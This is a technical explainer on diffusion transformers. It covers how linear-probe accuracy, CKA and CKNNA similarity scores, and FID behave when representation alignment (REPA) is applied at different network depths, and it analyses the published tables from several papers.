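# Linear-probe accuracy and generation quality across network depth: why better internal representations can accompany worse output

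## Diffusion transformers, linear probes and scores for generated images

A linear probe is a small linear classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a neural network, leaving the network itself unchanged. Its accuracy measures how easily a linear map can recover some property of the input from that layer, often the class of an image, such as macaw or fire truck. Probes also recover the class fairly well from the layers of networks that generate images. As these generators grow or train for longer, probe accuracy and image quality usually improve together, but not always. Engineers can train a generator to match, at one chosen layer, the features of a pretrained vision encoder. When they apply this matching at a deeper layer, probe accuracy at that layer rises and the generated images get worse. Similarly, a probe sometimes recovers a correct answer from the internal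 activations of a language model whose written answer is wrong.

Probe accuracy and image-quality scores each have their own conventions and limitations, and both are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how diffusion transformers work.

### From noise to image

Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion transformers, which the survey *Generative Models* (2026) describes as a dominant family of current architectures. Peebles and Xie (2022) introduced the design as DiT in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*. Ma, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) left the network unchanged in *SiT* but changed the training objective and sampling procedure.

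In both models, the transformer works only on compressed images called latents. A separate, pretrained autoencoder compresses a 256×256 colour image, which is 196,608 numbers, into a latent of 32×32 positions with four numbers each, or 4,096 in all. A matching decoder turns latents back into pixels.

To train a SiT, one takes the latent $x_*$ of a real image, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, picks a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

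$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_* + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ this is the clean latent, at $t=1$ pure noise. As $t$ grows the mixture moves along a straight line from one to the other, with velocity $\epsilon - x_*$. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and a class label $c$, and training pushes its output $v_\theta$ toward that velocity by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (\epsilon - x_*)\,\big\|^2$$

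Many different images could have produced the same noisy mixture, so the best available prediction is an average over all of them. As the noise decreases, this average goes from covering very different images to nearly matching a single one.

To generate an image, the sampler follows the line backwards from pure noise at $t=1$. It repeatedly uses the network's predicted velocity to take a small step, $x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v_\theta$, until it reaches $t=0$, and the decoder then produces the image. Ma and colleagues allow 250 network evaluations per image and get their best results from a variant that adds fresh noise during sampling. The original DiT differs mainly in predicting the noise instead of the velocity, on a fixed grid of 1,000 noise levels.

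Each of those 250 evaluations is a full pass through the same stack of layers. "Depth" means a layer's position in that stack, counted from the input, not how far the sampling has progressed.

Within one pass, the network first cuts the latent into patches of 2×2 positions, which gives 256 patches, and maps each patch linearly to a long vector (1,152 numbers in the largest model) with a signal for its position. Then come the layers, also called blocks. The vectors that a layer passes on, one for each patch, are its hidden states. A layer exchanges information between patches through attention, processes each patch separately through a small feed-forward network, and adds the result to what came in:

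$$h_{l+1} = h_l + r_l(h_l;\,t,c)$$

The hidden state after the last layer is therefore the patch embedding $h_0$ plus the sum of all the updates $r_l$. This running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Peebles and Xie start training with every update multiplied by zero, so an untrained DiT passes its patch embeddings through all the layers unchanged. The time and the class label enter at every layer as learned scales and shifts, which are the same for all patches.

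After the last layer, a normalisation and a linear map turn each hidden state into the predicted velocity for its patch. The final hidden states must therefore encode the velocity, with all its noise and fine detail, in a form that a linear map can extract. The training loss does not require them to encode the object's class in this way.

Most papers use the same four standard model sizes, with names such as SiT-XL/2, where the 2 is the patch size. The scores below are from Ma and colleagues and were measured after 400,000 training steps. FID, defined later, measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

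| Size | Layers | Numbers per hidden state | Parameters | FID of DiT | FID of SiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 12 | 384 | 33M | 68.4 | 57.6 |
| B | 12 | 768 | 130M | 43.5 | 33.0 |
| L | 24 | 1,024 | 458M | 23.3 | 18.8 |
| XL | 28 | 1,152 | 675M | 19.5 | 17.2 |

### What a linear probe measures

The probe in its usual form goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. For the features $h_k$ of layer $k$ they fit

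$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where the softmax turns the scores into probabilities over the classes. Only $W$ and $b$ are trainable. The network stays frozen, and no gradient flows back into it from the probe, so the measurement cannot alter the thing it measures. The share of correct predictions on images held back from the fitting is the probe accuracy. Because the fitting problem is convex, a low score is hard to blame on an unlucky optimisation that got stuck.

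A linear probe's accuracy measures how well a linear map can read the class from a layer's output, not how much information the layer holds. Each layer of a classifier computes its output from the layer before, so it can lose information about the image but cannot add any. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the sixteenth and last. The layers had rearranged class information already present in the pixels into a form that a linear map can use.

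The upward trend is not very surprising in a classifier, because the network itself ends in a linear classifier, but a generator has no such final layer. In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) probed a SiT-XL/2 after seven million training steps and found that accuracy peaks at layer 20 of 28 and then drops quickly. They suggest that the late layers have to move away from semantic content to produce fine detail. That is plausible, but the curve alone shows only that the class becomes harder for a linear probe to decode.

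Probing a generator takes one step that probing a classifier does not, because the network expects noisy input. The experimenter encodes a labelled photograph, adds noise at some chosen level, runs a single pass, records the hidden states of one layer and averages them over the patches:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h^{[n]}$$

The labels are normally the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Yu and colleagues normalise the averaged vectors, train the linear layer for 90 passes over the data, and report accuracy on ImageNet's validation images.

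A generator has no single probe accuracy, because accuracy depends on the layer, as the peak at layer 20 shows, and the effect of the layer depends on the noise level. *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) searched over both in diffusion models with an older convolutional architecture. Accuracy had a single peak across the combinations tested. The best features came from layers well past the middle of the network, with only a little noise on the image, but the best combination could shift with the model and the dataset. The paper reports the highest accuracy from this search. A researcher who fixes the layer and noise level beforehand reports a different quantity, which is lower unless that choice happens to be the best.

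Averaging over patches is also a choice, made partly for practical reasons. Without averaging, one SiT-XL/2 layer has 294,912 hidden-state values per image, so a probe for 1,000 classes would need about 295 million weights, compared with 1.2 million after averaging. But the average discards the arrangement of the patch vectors, so two sets of hidden states with the same vectors in different places give the same $\bar h$ and the same prediction. A generator has to put the beak on the bird's head, and a probe on averaged features hardly tests whether the generator's hidden states distinguish that placement from others.

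These generators also take the class label as an input. The scales and shifts carry it into the hidden state of every patch, and averaging does not remove it. If an experimenter supplied the true label, the probe's accuracy would very likely come partly from that input. Xiang and colleagues probed a class-conditional DiT with the label set to "null", a placeholder also used in training. They report no run with the label supplied, so their results don't show how large the effect is. Yu and colleagues state that they follow the same protocol.

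### Comparing the representations of two networks

A probe tests for one property, whereas two related scores compare the whole layout of two networks' representations without using labels. Both scores use a table for each network of the similarities between every pair of $n$ images. In these tables, $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the first network's features for images $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ is the same for the second network. The networks' hidden states can have quite different lengths because the scores compare only the tables.

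Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how far the two tables agree:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC subtracts averages from each table, multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products, apart from a constant factor. CKA is then a kind of correlation between the tables, with 1 for perfect agreement. It counts all pairs, including the great many pairs of images that have nothing to do with each other. CKNNA, which adds "nearest neighbour" to the name, keeps the form of the fraction and narrows the sum:

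$$\mathrm{CKNNA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{Align}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Align}(K,K)\;\mathrm{Align}(L,L)}}$$

Align is the same sum as HSIC, restricted to pairs in which image $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $i$ in both networks. Yu and colleagues used 10,000 images and $k=10$. With this score, they measured how similar other networks' representations were to those of DINOv2, a strong vision encoder trained without labels. SiT scored higher than MAE, an encoder trained to fill in masked patches, but lower than MoCov3, another label-free encoder. SiT's similarity to DINOv2 increased slowly with model size and training time.

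### Scoring the images

The standard score for generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares two whole collections of images and gives no verdict on any single one. The evaluator passes 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and keeps 2,048 internal features for each. The ImageNet training images go through the same network. The evaluator then summarises each collection by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, as if the features followed a Gaussian distribution, and computes

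$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. With a single feature the formula shrinks to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 4 over the real images, and mean 11 and standard deviation 2 over the generated ones. The distance is $1^2+2^2=5$, and most of it comes from the generator's lack of variety. A second generator with mean 12 and the full standard deviation of 4 scores $2^2+0=4$, which is better, although its average is further off.

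Now suppose that half of the real images have the value 6 and half have 14. Their mean is again 10 and their standard deviation 4. Because FID compares only means and covariances, a generator whose outputs form a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a perfect score of zero, even though nearly all its images have values that no real image has.

Two other scores use the same classifier. sFID repeats the calculation with intermediate features that keep some spatial layout, to detect errors in how an image is arranged. The Inception Score, for which higher is better, uses the classifier's predicted labels. It rises when the classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the collection.

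FID also depends heavily on classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that exaggerates the effect of the class label. The sampler runs the network with the label and with the null label, then extrapolates from one prediction to the other:

$$\hat v = v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

A guidance scale of $s=1$ gives ordinary sampling. Ma and colleagues lowered the FID of their fully trained SiT-XL from 8.3 to 2.06 by raising $s$ to 1.5, without changing the model's weights, so comparing two FIDs means little unless both use the same guidance scale. Peebles and Xie warn that small implementation details also affect the score.

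### The lowest FID and the best images

FID is itself measured in the feature space of one network, Inception-v3, which learned its features by classifying ImageNet photographs. The score therefore does not reflect differences between images that Inception-v3 discards. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, tested how much this matters by using the Fréchet distance as a training loss. Earlier attempts had largely failed because a stable estimate of the distance needs tens of thousands of images, far more than fit in one training batch. Yang's team kept running averages of the feature statistics and sent gradients only through the current batch of 1,024 images.

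They fine-tuned the same generator several times, each time lowering the distance in a different encoder's feature space. To judge the results more broadly, they defined a second score, FDr⁶. For each of six encoders, including Inception-v3, it divides the generated images' distance from the training set by that of real validation images, then averages the six ratios, so real validation images score exactly 1.

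| Images | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| Generator before fine-tuning | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Fine-tuned on Inception-v3 features | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| Fine-tuned on DINOv2 features | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| Fine-tuned on MAE features | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| Fine-tuned on SigLIP features | 7.71 | 5.85 |

The two scores rank the fine-tuned models in exactly opposite order. Yang and colleagues judged that models with far higher FIDs produced images with better object structure than the model with an FID of 0.81. They based this on their own inspection of the samples and on FDr⁶, because that model was not included in their human vote, which had 17 participants and 2,929 valid votes. In that vote, people preferred real validation images, with an FID of 1.68, to images from the best generator tested, whose FID was 0.77. As a stress test, Yang and colleagues also trained a model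 with a hundred times the usual learning rate. It had an FID of 2.09 and a very high Inception Score of 660, but its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

Yu and colleagues, and others who vary the depth of alignment, judge worse generation mainly by a higher FID. The scores they report alongside it use the same classifier, so they offer only a partial check. Still, the failures that Yang and colleagues describe arose in models trained to lower FID, at values near or below that of real photographs. The aligned generators were not trained on FID, and without guidance those of size L score around 10, which leaves plenty of room for real improvement. Yang and colleagues also found that the aligned SiT-XL/2 did better than the plain version on both FID (1.42 against 2.12) and FDr⁶ (5.45 against 8.44). The two scores are not fully independent evidence that alignment helps, since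 DINOv2 is both the encoder that the generator learned to match and one of the six behind FDr⁶, and the aligned model also used guidance for only part of the sampling.

A gap of a point or more between two such generators, under the same sampler and guidance, is therefore decent evidence that one makes worse images. A gap of a few hundredths is too small to show this, because scores for the same model can differ by that much. The plain SiT-XL/2 scored 2.06 in its original paper and 2.12 when Yang and colleagues remeasured it.

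## How the depth of alignment changes probe accuracy and image quality

Yu and colleagues' method, representation alignment (REPA), matches a generator to a vision encoder by adding one term to the SiT training loss. The term can apply to any layer, and the position of that layer is the alignment depth. They compared six depths in otherwise identical networks, and this comparison is the main evidence that probe accuracy and image quality can move in opposite directions.

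### The alignment loss

Each training image goes through two networks. The teacher, a frozen pretrained encoder such as DINOv2, receives the clean image and returns one feature vector $y^{[n]}$ for each patch $n$. The generator receives the noisy latent $x_t$ of the same image, as in ordinary training, and has a hidden state $h_l^{[n]}$ for each patch after layer $l$. The loss compares the two networks patch by patch, so Yu and colleagues interpolate the teacher's positional embeddings to give it the same number of patches as the generator.

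The two sets of vectors often differ in length (1,152 numbers in SiT-XL/2 and 768 in the base-size DINOv2), and even vectors of equal length need not use the same coordinates. A small trainable network, the projection head $g_\phi$, therefore maps each hidden state into the teacher's feature space. It has three layers and processes every patch separately. The alignment loss is the average similarity between the projected vectors and the teacher's vectors, with a minus sign so that lower is better:

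$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REPA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(y^{[n]},\,g_\phi(h_l^{[n]})\big)\right]$$

In most of the experiments, sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the depth comparison, Yu's group used a contrastive objective called NT-Xent, which also penalises similarity to teacher vectors that do not match. After 400,000 steps, the two objectives gave nearly the same FID, 10.0 with NT-Xent and 9.9 with the cosine.

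Training then minimises the sum of the old loss and the new one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{velocity}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REPA}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is usually 0.5. In a SiT-XL/2, doubling it to 1.0 lowered the FID only from 7.9 to 7.8, and halving it to 0.25 raised the FID to 8.6. The teacher and the projection head play no part after training, and the generator samples images exactly as a plain SiT does.

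The generator can only partially match the teacher's features, because it has to infer the features of a clean image from a noisy one. In *U-REPA*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the cosine similarity reached only about 0.63 during training in a SiT-L/2. Some of that similarity comes from the projection head. In *Representation Conditioning for Generation*, Razavi, Leng and Zheng (2026) compared the layers of an aligned SiT-XL/2 with DINOv2 by CKNNA and found that the head's output was closer to DINOv2 than any layer of the generator was. Because the head is nonlinear, a hidden state can score well on the alignment loss even if a linear probe predicts the class from it rather poorly. Researchers therefore have to measure probe accuracy at the aligned layer.

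The depth $l$ also determines which layers the alignment loss trains directly. Its gradient runs backwards from layer $l$ to the input, so it updates the head and layers 1 to $l$, while the later layers learn from the velocity loss alone. In a 24-layer SiT-L/2 aligned at layer 8, both losses train the first eight layers and only the velocity loss trains the other 16. Moving the alignment to layer 16 reduces the number of layers trained by the velocity loss alone to eight.

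### Probe accuracy without alignment

Probe accuracy varies from layer to layer even in a generator trained without a teacher. In the 28-layer SiT-XL/2, it peaks at layer 20. Yu and colleagues found a similar trend in a DiT-XL/2. Both networks were trained for seven million steps, and even their best layers had much lower probe accuracy than DINOv2.

Layer 20 is 71% of the way through the network, which corresponds to about layer 17 in a 24-layer network. Yu's group gives no probe accuracy for an unaligned SiT-L/2, so it is unclear whether the smaller model has the same profile after its much shorter training. If it does, accuracy would rise even without alignment from layer 6 to layer 16, the range that the depth comparison covers.

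### Six alignment depths

Yu and colleagues trained six SiT-L/2 networks that differed only in alignment depth, each for 400,000 steps with DINOv2-L as the teacher and $\lambda=0.5$. They sampled from each network without guidance and probed it at its own aligned layer.

| Alignment depth | FID | sFID | Inception Score | Probe accuracy at the aligned layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 18.8 | 5.29 | 72.0 | not reported |
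| 6 | 10.3 | 5.23 | 106.5 | 66.2% |
| 8 | 10.0 | 5.09 | 106.6 | 68.1% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 5.50 | 105.0 | 68.6% |
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.14 | 100.2 | 69.4% |
| 14 | 11.6 | 5.61 | 99.5 | 70.0% |
| 16 | 12.1 | 5.34 | 96.1 | 71.1% |

Between depths 8 and 16, probe accuracy rises by 3.0 percentage points while FID gets worse by 2.1. The Inception Score also worsens at every step.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. Rank the six aligned networks from lowest to highest FID, then from lowest to highest accuracy, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of network $i$. Four networks have the same rank in both lists. The networks aligned at layers 6 and 8 are each one place off, so the squared differences add up to 2:

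$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{6\times 35}\approx +0.94$$

A higher FID means worse images, so the positive correlation between probe accuracy and FID means that networks with higher probe accuracy generated worse images. Only six of the 720 possible orderings of six networks would give a correlation this high, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, accuracy rises at every step in depth, so the rankings by accuracy and by depth are identical, and the correlation between FID and depth is also 0.94. The table is good evidence that, past layer 8, deeper alignment gives worse images, but we can't tell from it whether the higher accuracy contributes to this.

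"Worse" here means worse than at the best depth. Aligning at layer 16 still lowers FID by 6.7 points relative to the unaligned network, about three quarters of the 8.8-point improvement at layer 8. sFID, a variant of FID whose features include some spatial layout, varies with no obvious trend across depths, and the unaligned network's sFID of 5.29 is better than that of the networks aligned at layers 10, 14 and 16. The large improvement in FID therefore does not prove that alignment at any depth also improves how the generator arranges an image.

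From depth 6 to depth 8, accuracy rises by 1.9 points but FID improves by only 0.3, and the table has one run per depth with no error bars. Yu and colleagues also list FIDs of 9.7 and 10.0, also 0.3 apart, for an aligned SiT-L/2 after 400,000 steps, in two tables whose descriptions of the set-up differ slightly. These numbers fit either a real optimum near layer 8 or a flat stretch that ends there. They tested nothing shallower than layer 6, so the table does not show at what depth alignment becomes too shallow.

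They chose to align layer 8 in the 24-layer and 28-layer models and layer 4 in the 12-layer SiT-B/2. They believe that aligning an early layer lets the later layers model fine detail. When they kept the depth at 8 and changed the teacher, higher probe accuracy mostly came with a lower (better) FID, so probe accuracy and image quality do not conflict in general.

### A probe that moves with the loss

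The values in the accuracy column are also hard to compare because Yu's group probed each network at the layer where it was aligned, layer 6 in one and layer 16 in the other. The hidden states at layer 16 have passed through ten more layers, which might have made the class easier to decode regardless of where the alignment loss was applied.

Write $A(d,l)$ for the probe accuracy at layer $l$ of a network aligned at depth $d$. The published figures are all of the form $A(d,d)$. The gain of 3.0 points between depths 8 and 16 is then the sum of two effects:

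$$A(16,16)-A(8,8)=\underbrace{A(16,16)-A(8,16)}_{\text{moving the loss}}+\underbrace{A(8,16)-A(8,8)}_{\text{eight more layers}}$$

The accuracy at layer 16 of the network aligned at layer 8, $A(8,16)$, is unknown. If it is 71.1%, moving the alignment loss from layer 8 to layer 16 did nothing for accuracy at layer 16, and the whole gain came from probing a later layer. Deeper alignment would then make the images worse without improving the representation at that layer, which is much less puzzling. If $A(8,16)$ is instead 66%, moving the loss raised accuracy at layer 16 by 5.1 points, and accuracy in the network aligned at layer 8 fell by 2.1 points between layers 8 and 16. The table is compatible with both cases.

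Probing the same layer in all six networks would separate the two effects, because every probe would then follow the same number of layers. The answer would still be incomplete, since that layer would come before the aligned layer in some networks and after it in others. Probing every layer of every network would show whether deeper alignment raises accuracy throughout the network or only moves the peak. For six networks with 24 layers each, this takes 144 probes instead of six. To probe every layer of two networks, Razavi and colleagues shortened the training of each probe from the usual 90 passes over the data to 20.

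Two studies have probed aligned networks layer by layer. Yu and colleagues probed a SiT-XL/2 that they had aligned for a million steps, and found it much closer to DINOv2 than the unaligned network was. Razavi and colleagues probed two aligned SiT-XL/2 networks after 400,000 steps, with the null label and a noise level of $t=0.25$. All of these networks were aligned at layer 8, so the probes give $A(8,l)$ for a larger model but no values for any other alignment depth. The gain of 3.0 points therefore remains unexplained.

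The probes by Razavi's group do help with a related question, whether high class decodability in the later layers is itself harmful. One of their networks used ordinary REPA, and the other used their own method, RECON, which keeps the projection head after training instead of discarding it. RECON averages the head's output over the patches into one extra vector, which the layers after layer 8 can attend to. During training, this vector comes from DINOv2's features of the clean image, and the generator receives it only when $t$ is below 0.5.

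In those later layers, RECON raised mean probe accuracy by 4.9% and mean CKNNA with DINOv2 by 21.2%, compared with REPA. FID fell from 7.83 to 3.25. Classes can evidently be more decodable late in a generator that also produces better images. The two experiments differ, though, because deeper alignment constrains late hidden states, whereas RECON gives the late layers an extra input vector that need not affect their output. The researchers removed this vector before probing, but the patches had already attended to it and could have copied class information from it. RECON's images also covered less of the variety in real images, with recall, a standard estimate of that coverage, dropping from 0.65 to 0.56.

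### Other depth comparisons

Several groups have since varied the alignment depth in the 12-layer SiT-B/2. *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary REPA and its own variant, sREPA, which also matches the similarities between the patches of one image. *AHPA* (2026) tested another variant. *Learning Diffusion Models with Flexible Representation Guidance* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used two teachers. It kept the alignment with one teacher's image features at layer 4 and varied the layer only for the other teacher, a vision-language model given both the image and a caption. The table gives the FIDs. Xu's group trained for 100,000 steps and Wang and Zhou's for 200,000.

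| Method | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPA (Xu and colleagues) | – | – | 46.2 | 47.1 | 51.6 | – |
| sREPA (Xu and colleagues) | – | – | 39.3 | 41.2 | 45.5 | – |
| *AHPA* | 31.4 | 30.7 | 31.6 | – | 32.2 | – |
| Vision-language features (Wang and colleagues) | 25.9 | – | 25.9 | 24.8 | 24.6 | 26.4 |

Only comparisons within a row mean much. For a SiT-B/2 trained for 100,000 steps with alignment at layer 4, Yu and colleagues report an FID of 49.5, whereas Xu's group measured 46.2 in this test.

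The two rows from Xu's group agree with the original result. Moving the alignment from a third of the way through the network (layer 4 of 12 or layer 8 of 24) to two thirds raised the FID by 12% for REPA in the small model and by 21% in SiT-L/2. Layer 4 was the shallowest layer that Xu's group tried, so the true optimum may be earlier. In *AHPA* the best layer was layer 3, although the paper's four FIDs differ by only 1.5. Aligning layers 3, 4 and 8 at the same time gave an FID of 32.9, worse than aligning any one of them.

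Aligning the generator with the vision-language features worked best at layer 8, two thirds of the way through the network. Wang and colleagues averaged these features into one vector for the whole image and compared it with the average of the generator's hidden states. This constrains the hidden states far less than a separate target for each of 256 patches. When they removed the image teacher and used the vision-language features alone, layers 4 and 8 gave nearly the same result, 45.5 and 45.6. The best depth therefore depends on the target and on what else the generator has to match.

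Other targets still favour early layers. *SRA 2* (2026) uses features from the image autoencoder instead of a vision encoder, and its images became gradually worse as the loss moved deeper. It applies the loss at layer 2 of 12, layer 8 of 24 and layer 8 of 28 for the three model sizes. Since autoencoder features serve mainly to reconstruct the image, the problem with deep alignment is unlikely to be specific to teachers rich in class information. In *DiverseDiT* (2026), the effect of moving the loss from layer 5 to layer 8 varied with model size. With RECON, depth made little difference in a SiT-XL/2. Razavi and colleagues report FIDs of 3.26, 3.25 and 3.38 for depths 6, 8 and 10, but changing the depth in RECON also changes where the extra vector enters the network.

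The best alignment depth also depends on the architecture. Some generators have skip connections, which carry the output of an early layer directly to a matching late layer. When Tian and colleagues added these connections to a SiT, the best alignment depth moved to the middle of the network. The same happened in their U-Net version, which also reduces the spatial resolution in its middle layers. *PixelU* (2026) describes a U-shaped transformer that works directly on pixels, and aligning its middle layers also worked best. This lowered the FID from 30.88 to 26.86, while shallower or deeper alignment was slightly worse.

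To explain these results, Tian and colleagues argue that alignment works best in the early layers of a plain diffusion transformer because those layers are rich in semantic content, and that skip connections shift this content to the middle layers. Linear-probe results do not support their claim about the early layers. In the plain SiT-XL/2, the class is easiest to decode at layer 20, yet Yu's group aligns that model at layer 8.

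Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a rather different rule in *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers*. They ran many short training runs, each aligning one layer of the teacher with one layer of the generator. Alignment improved the FID most where a linear map could not yet recover the teacher's features from the generator. Ranking the runs by this gap in recoverability gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by improvement in FID, whereas ranking them by CKA, which measures existing similarity, gave nearly the reverse order. If this holds more widely, a layer that already resembles the teacher has little to gain from alignment. That would fit the poor results of deep alignment in a plain SiT, at least up to the layer where accuracy peaks, but it would not explain why very early layers sometimes do worse, as layer 2 did in *AHPA*.

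Deep alignment can also cancel the benefit. *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a pixel generator with an eight-layer encoder and a four-layer decoder, whose sampling method relies on the representation that the encoder learns. Its best configuration reached an FID of 3.28, but the FID was 8.97 with the alignment loss on the last encoder layer. That was about as bad as removing either the alignment loss or a narrow bottleneck in the network, which gave FIDs between 7.85 and 8.99.

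The depth tables in these papers report image scores but no probe accuracy, so they can confirm only half of the original pattern. *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) reports both image scores and classification accuracy. It aligns a class token, one extra vector that represents the whole image, and moves the alignment loss between block 8 and block 28. It measures accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of a linear probe. This classifier assigns an image to the class of the training images with the most similar features. All networks were trained for 100,000 steps.

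| Block with the class-token loss | FID | Accuracy from the class token | Accuracy from the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18.98 | 52.6% | 25.3% |
| 12 | 21.01 | 59.7% | 22.7% |
| 18 | 19.25 | 63.6% | 28.4% |
| 20 | 17.14 | 40.6% | 26.2% |
| 24 | 18.62 | 39.0% | 24.0% |
| 28 | 19.64 | 66.5% | 20.1% |

Here depth and FID are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.14. Class-token accuracy has a correlation of +0.77 with FID, so networks with a more decodable class token again tended to make worse images, and this time depth cannot explain it. With only six networks this is weak evidence, since about one in twenty random orderings would give a correlation at least that high. Patch accuracy has a correlation of −0.54 with FID, so better patch features went with better images, but this evidence is even weaker. Class-token accuracy also drops by 23 points between blocks 18 and 20, then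 recovers at block 28. Such jumps look more like unstable runs than a smooth effect of depth.

The paper notes that each accuracy is measured at the block where the loss is applied, so the sweep changes the position of the loss and the probe together. Like the original REPA comparison, the sweep therefore does not show how probe accuracy at a fixed block would change as the loss moves deeper.

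## When probe accuracy and image quality improve together, and when they do not

Whether probe accuracy and image quality improve together depends largely on what the experimenters change. The two improved together in most earlier comparisons of generators, which mainly varied model size and training length, but not in the comparison of alignment depths.

### Larger models and longer training

Image GPT, a model from OpenAI, was an early large test of the idea that better generators learn better representations. In *Generative Pretraining From Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020) trained a GPT-2-type transformer, without labels, to predict the pixels of small images one after another. They measured generative performance by the loss on held-out images, where lower loss means better next-pixel prediction, rather than by FID. Linear-probe accuracy rose as this loss fell during training,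 and larger models did better on both measures. On ImageNet, probe accuracy at the best layer was 41.9% for the model with 76 million parameters, 54.5% with 455 million and 60.3% with 1.4 billion.

In a post about *Image GPT*, OpenAI concluded that better generative performance "directly translates into better feature quality". In the paper, however, Chen and Radford's group found that larger models had higher probe accuracy than smaller ones at the same validation loss, so size affected accuracy in some way that the loss did not capture. El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues later found that loss and accuracy also improved together in AIM, another family of models that generate images piece by piece. As the models grew from 0.6 billion to 7 billion parameters, validation loss fell from 0.312 to 0.299 and average accuracy on 15 recognition benchmarks rose. They measured accuracy with an attentive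 probe, which learns how much weight to give each patch instead of averaging them all equally.

Xiang and colleagues made the comparison with FID in diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They saved an older model, DDPM, at six points between 150 and 2,000 passes over the data. FID and probe accuracy improved together at first. After about 1,000 passes, accuracy began to fall while FID kept improving. They attribute this to the network learning the general content of images early and spending the rest of training on details too fine to see.

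Training with fewer noise levels or a narrower range of noise made FID much worse but lowered the highest probe accuracy by less than three points. With only 64 noise levels instead of 1,000, the model could not generate meaningful images, yet a probe could still decode classes from its features quite well, and better than from those of the other weakened models.

When Xiang's group replaced DDPM with a stronger diffusion model, EDM, probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.5% to 95.9% and FID improved too. But EDM also had a larger network, a different mathematical formulation and, on this dataset, data augmentation, so the comparison doesn't show which of the changes improved either measure.

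REPA follows the same pattern when the teacher stays fixed. Yu and colleagues aligned three sizes of SiT with DINOv2-B and measured them at four points up to 400,000 steps. Probe accuracy and FID improved together during training, and larger models improved faster on both. At 400,000 steps, FID was 24.4 for size B, 9.7 for L and 7.9 for XL.

### Seven teachers at one depth

Changing the teacher encoder also moves probe accuracy and image quality in the same direction. Yu's group aligned layer 8 of a SiT-L/2 with each of seven encoders, again for 400,000 steps. Two of the encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, had been trained on images paired with captions, and the other five on images alone.

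| Teacher | FID | Probe accuracy at layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| MAE-L | 12.5 | 57.3% |
| DINO-B | 11.9 | 59.3% |
| MoCov3-L | 11.9 | 63.0% |
| I-JEPA-H | 11.6 | 62.1% |
| CLIP-L | 11.0 | 67.2% |
| SigLIP-L | 10.2 | 68.8% |
| DINOv2-L | 10.0 | 68.1% |

Rank the seven networks by FID and by accuracy, each from lowest to highest. DINO and MoCov3 have the same FID, so they share the rank 5.5. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 105.5, and Spearman's formula gives

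$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 105.5}{7\times 48}\approx -0.88$$

This short formula is exact only without ties. Correcting for the tie gives a correlation of −0.90. Fewer than one in a hundred random orderings would give a value this far below zero. Teachers that made the class more decodable also gave better images. All the probes use layer 8, so their accuracies are comparable, unlike those in the depth comparison.

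Probe accuracy and FID are less closely related among the better teachers. Yu and colleagues also tried the base and giant sizes of DINOv2, which both gave an accuracy of 65.7%, with FIDs of 9.7 and 9.8 respectively. Both have lower accuracy than DINOv2-L and slightly better FID, though differences of 0.2 or 0.3 could easily be noise. The difference between DINOv2-B and CLIP-L is less likely to be noise, since aligning with DINOv2-B gave an accuracy 1.5 points lower but improved the FID by 1.3. A later comparison of 27 encoders, discussed below, suggests that the spatial structure of a teacher's features predicts image quality better than their class information does.

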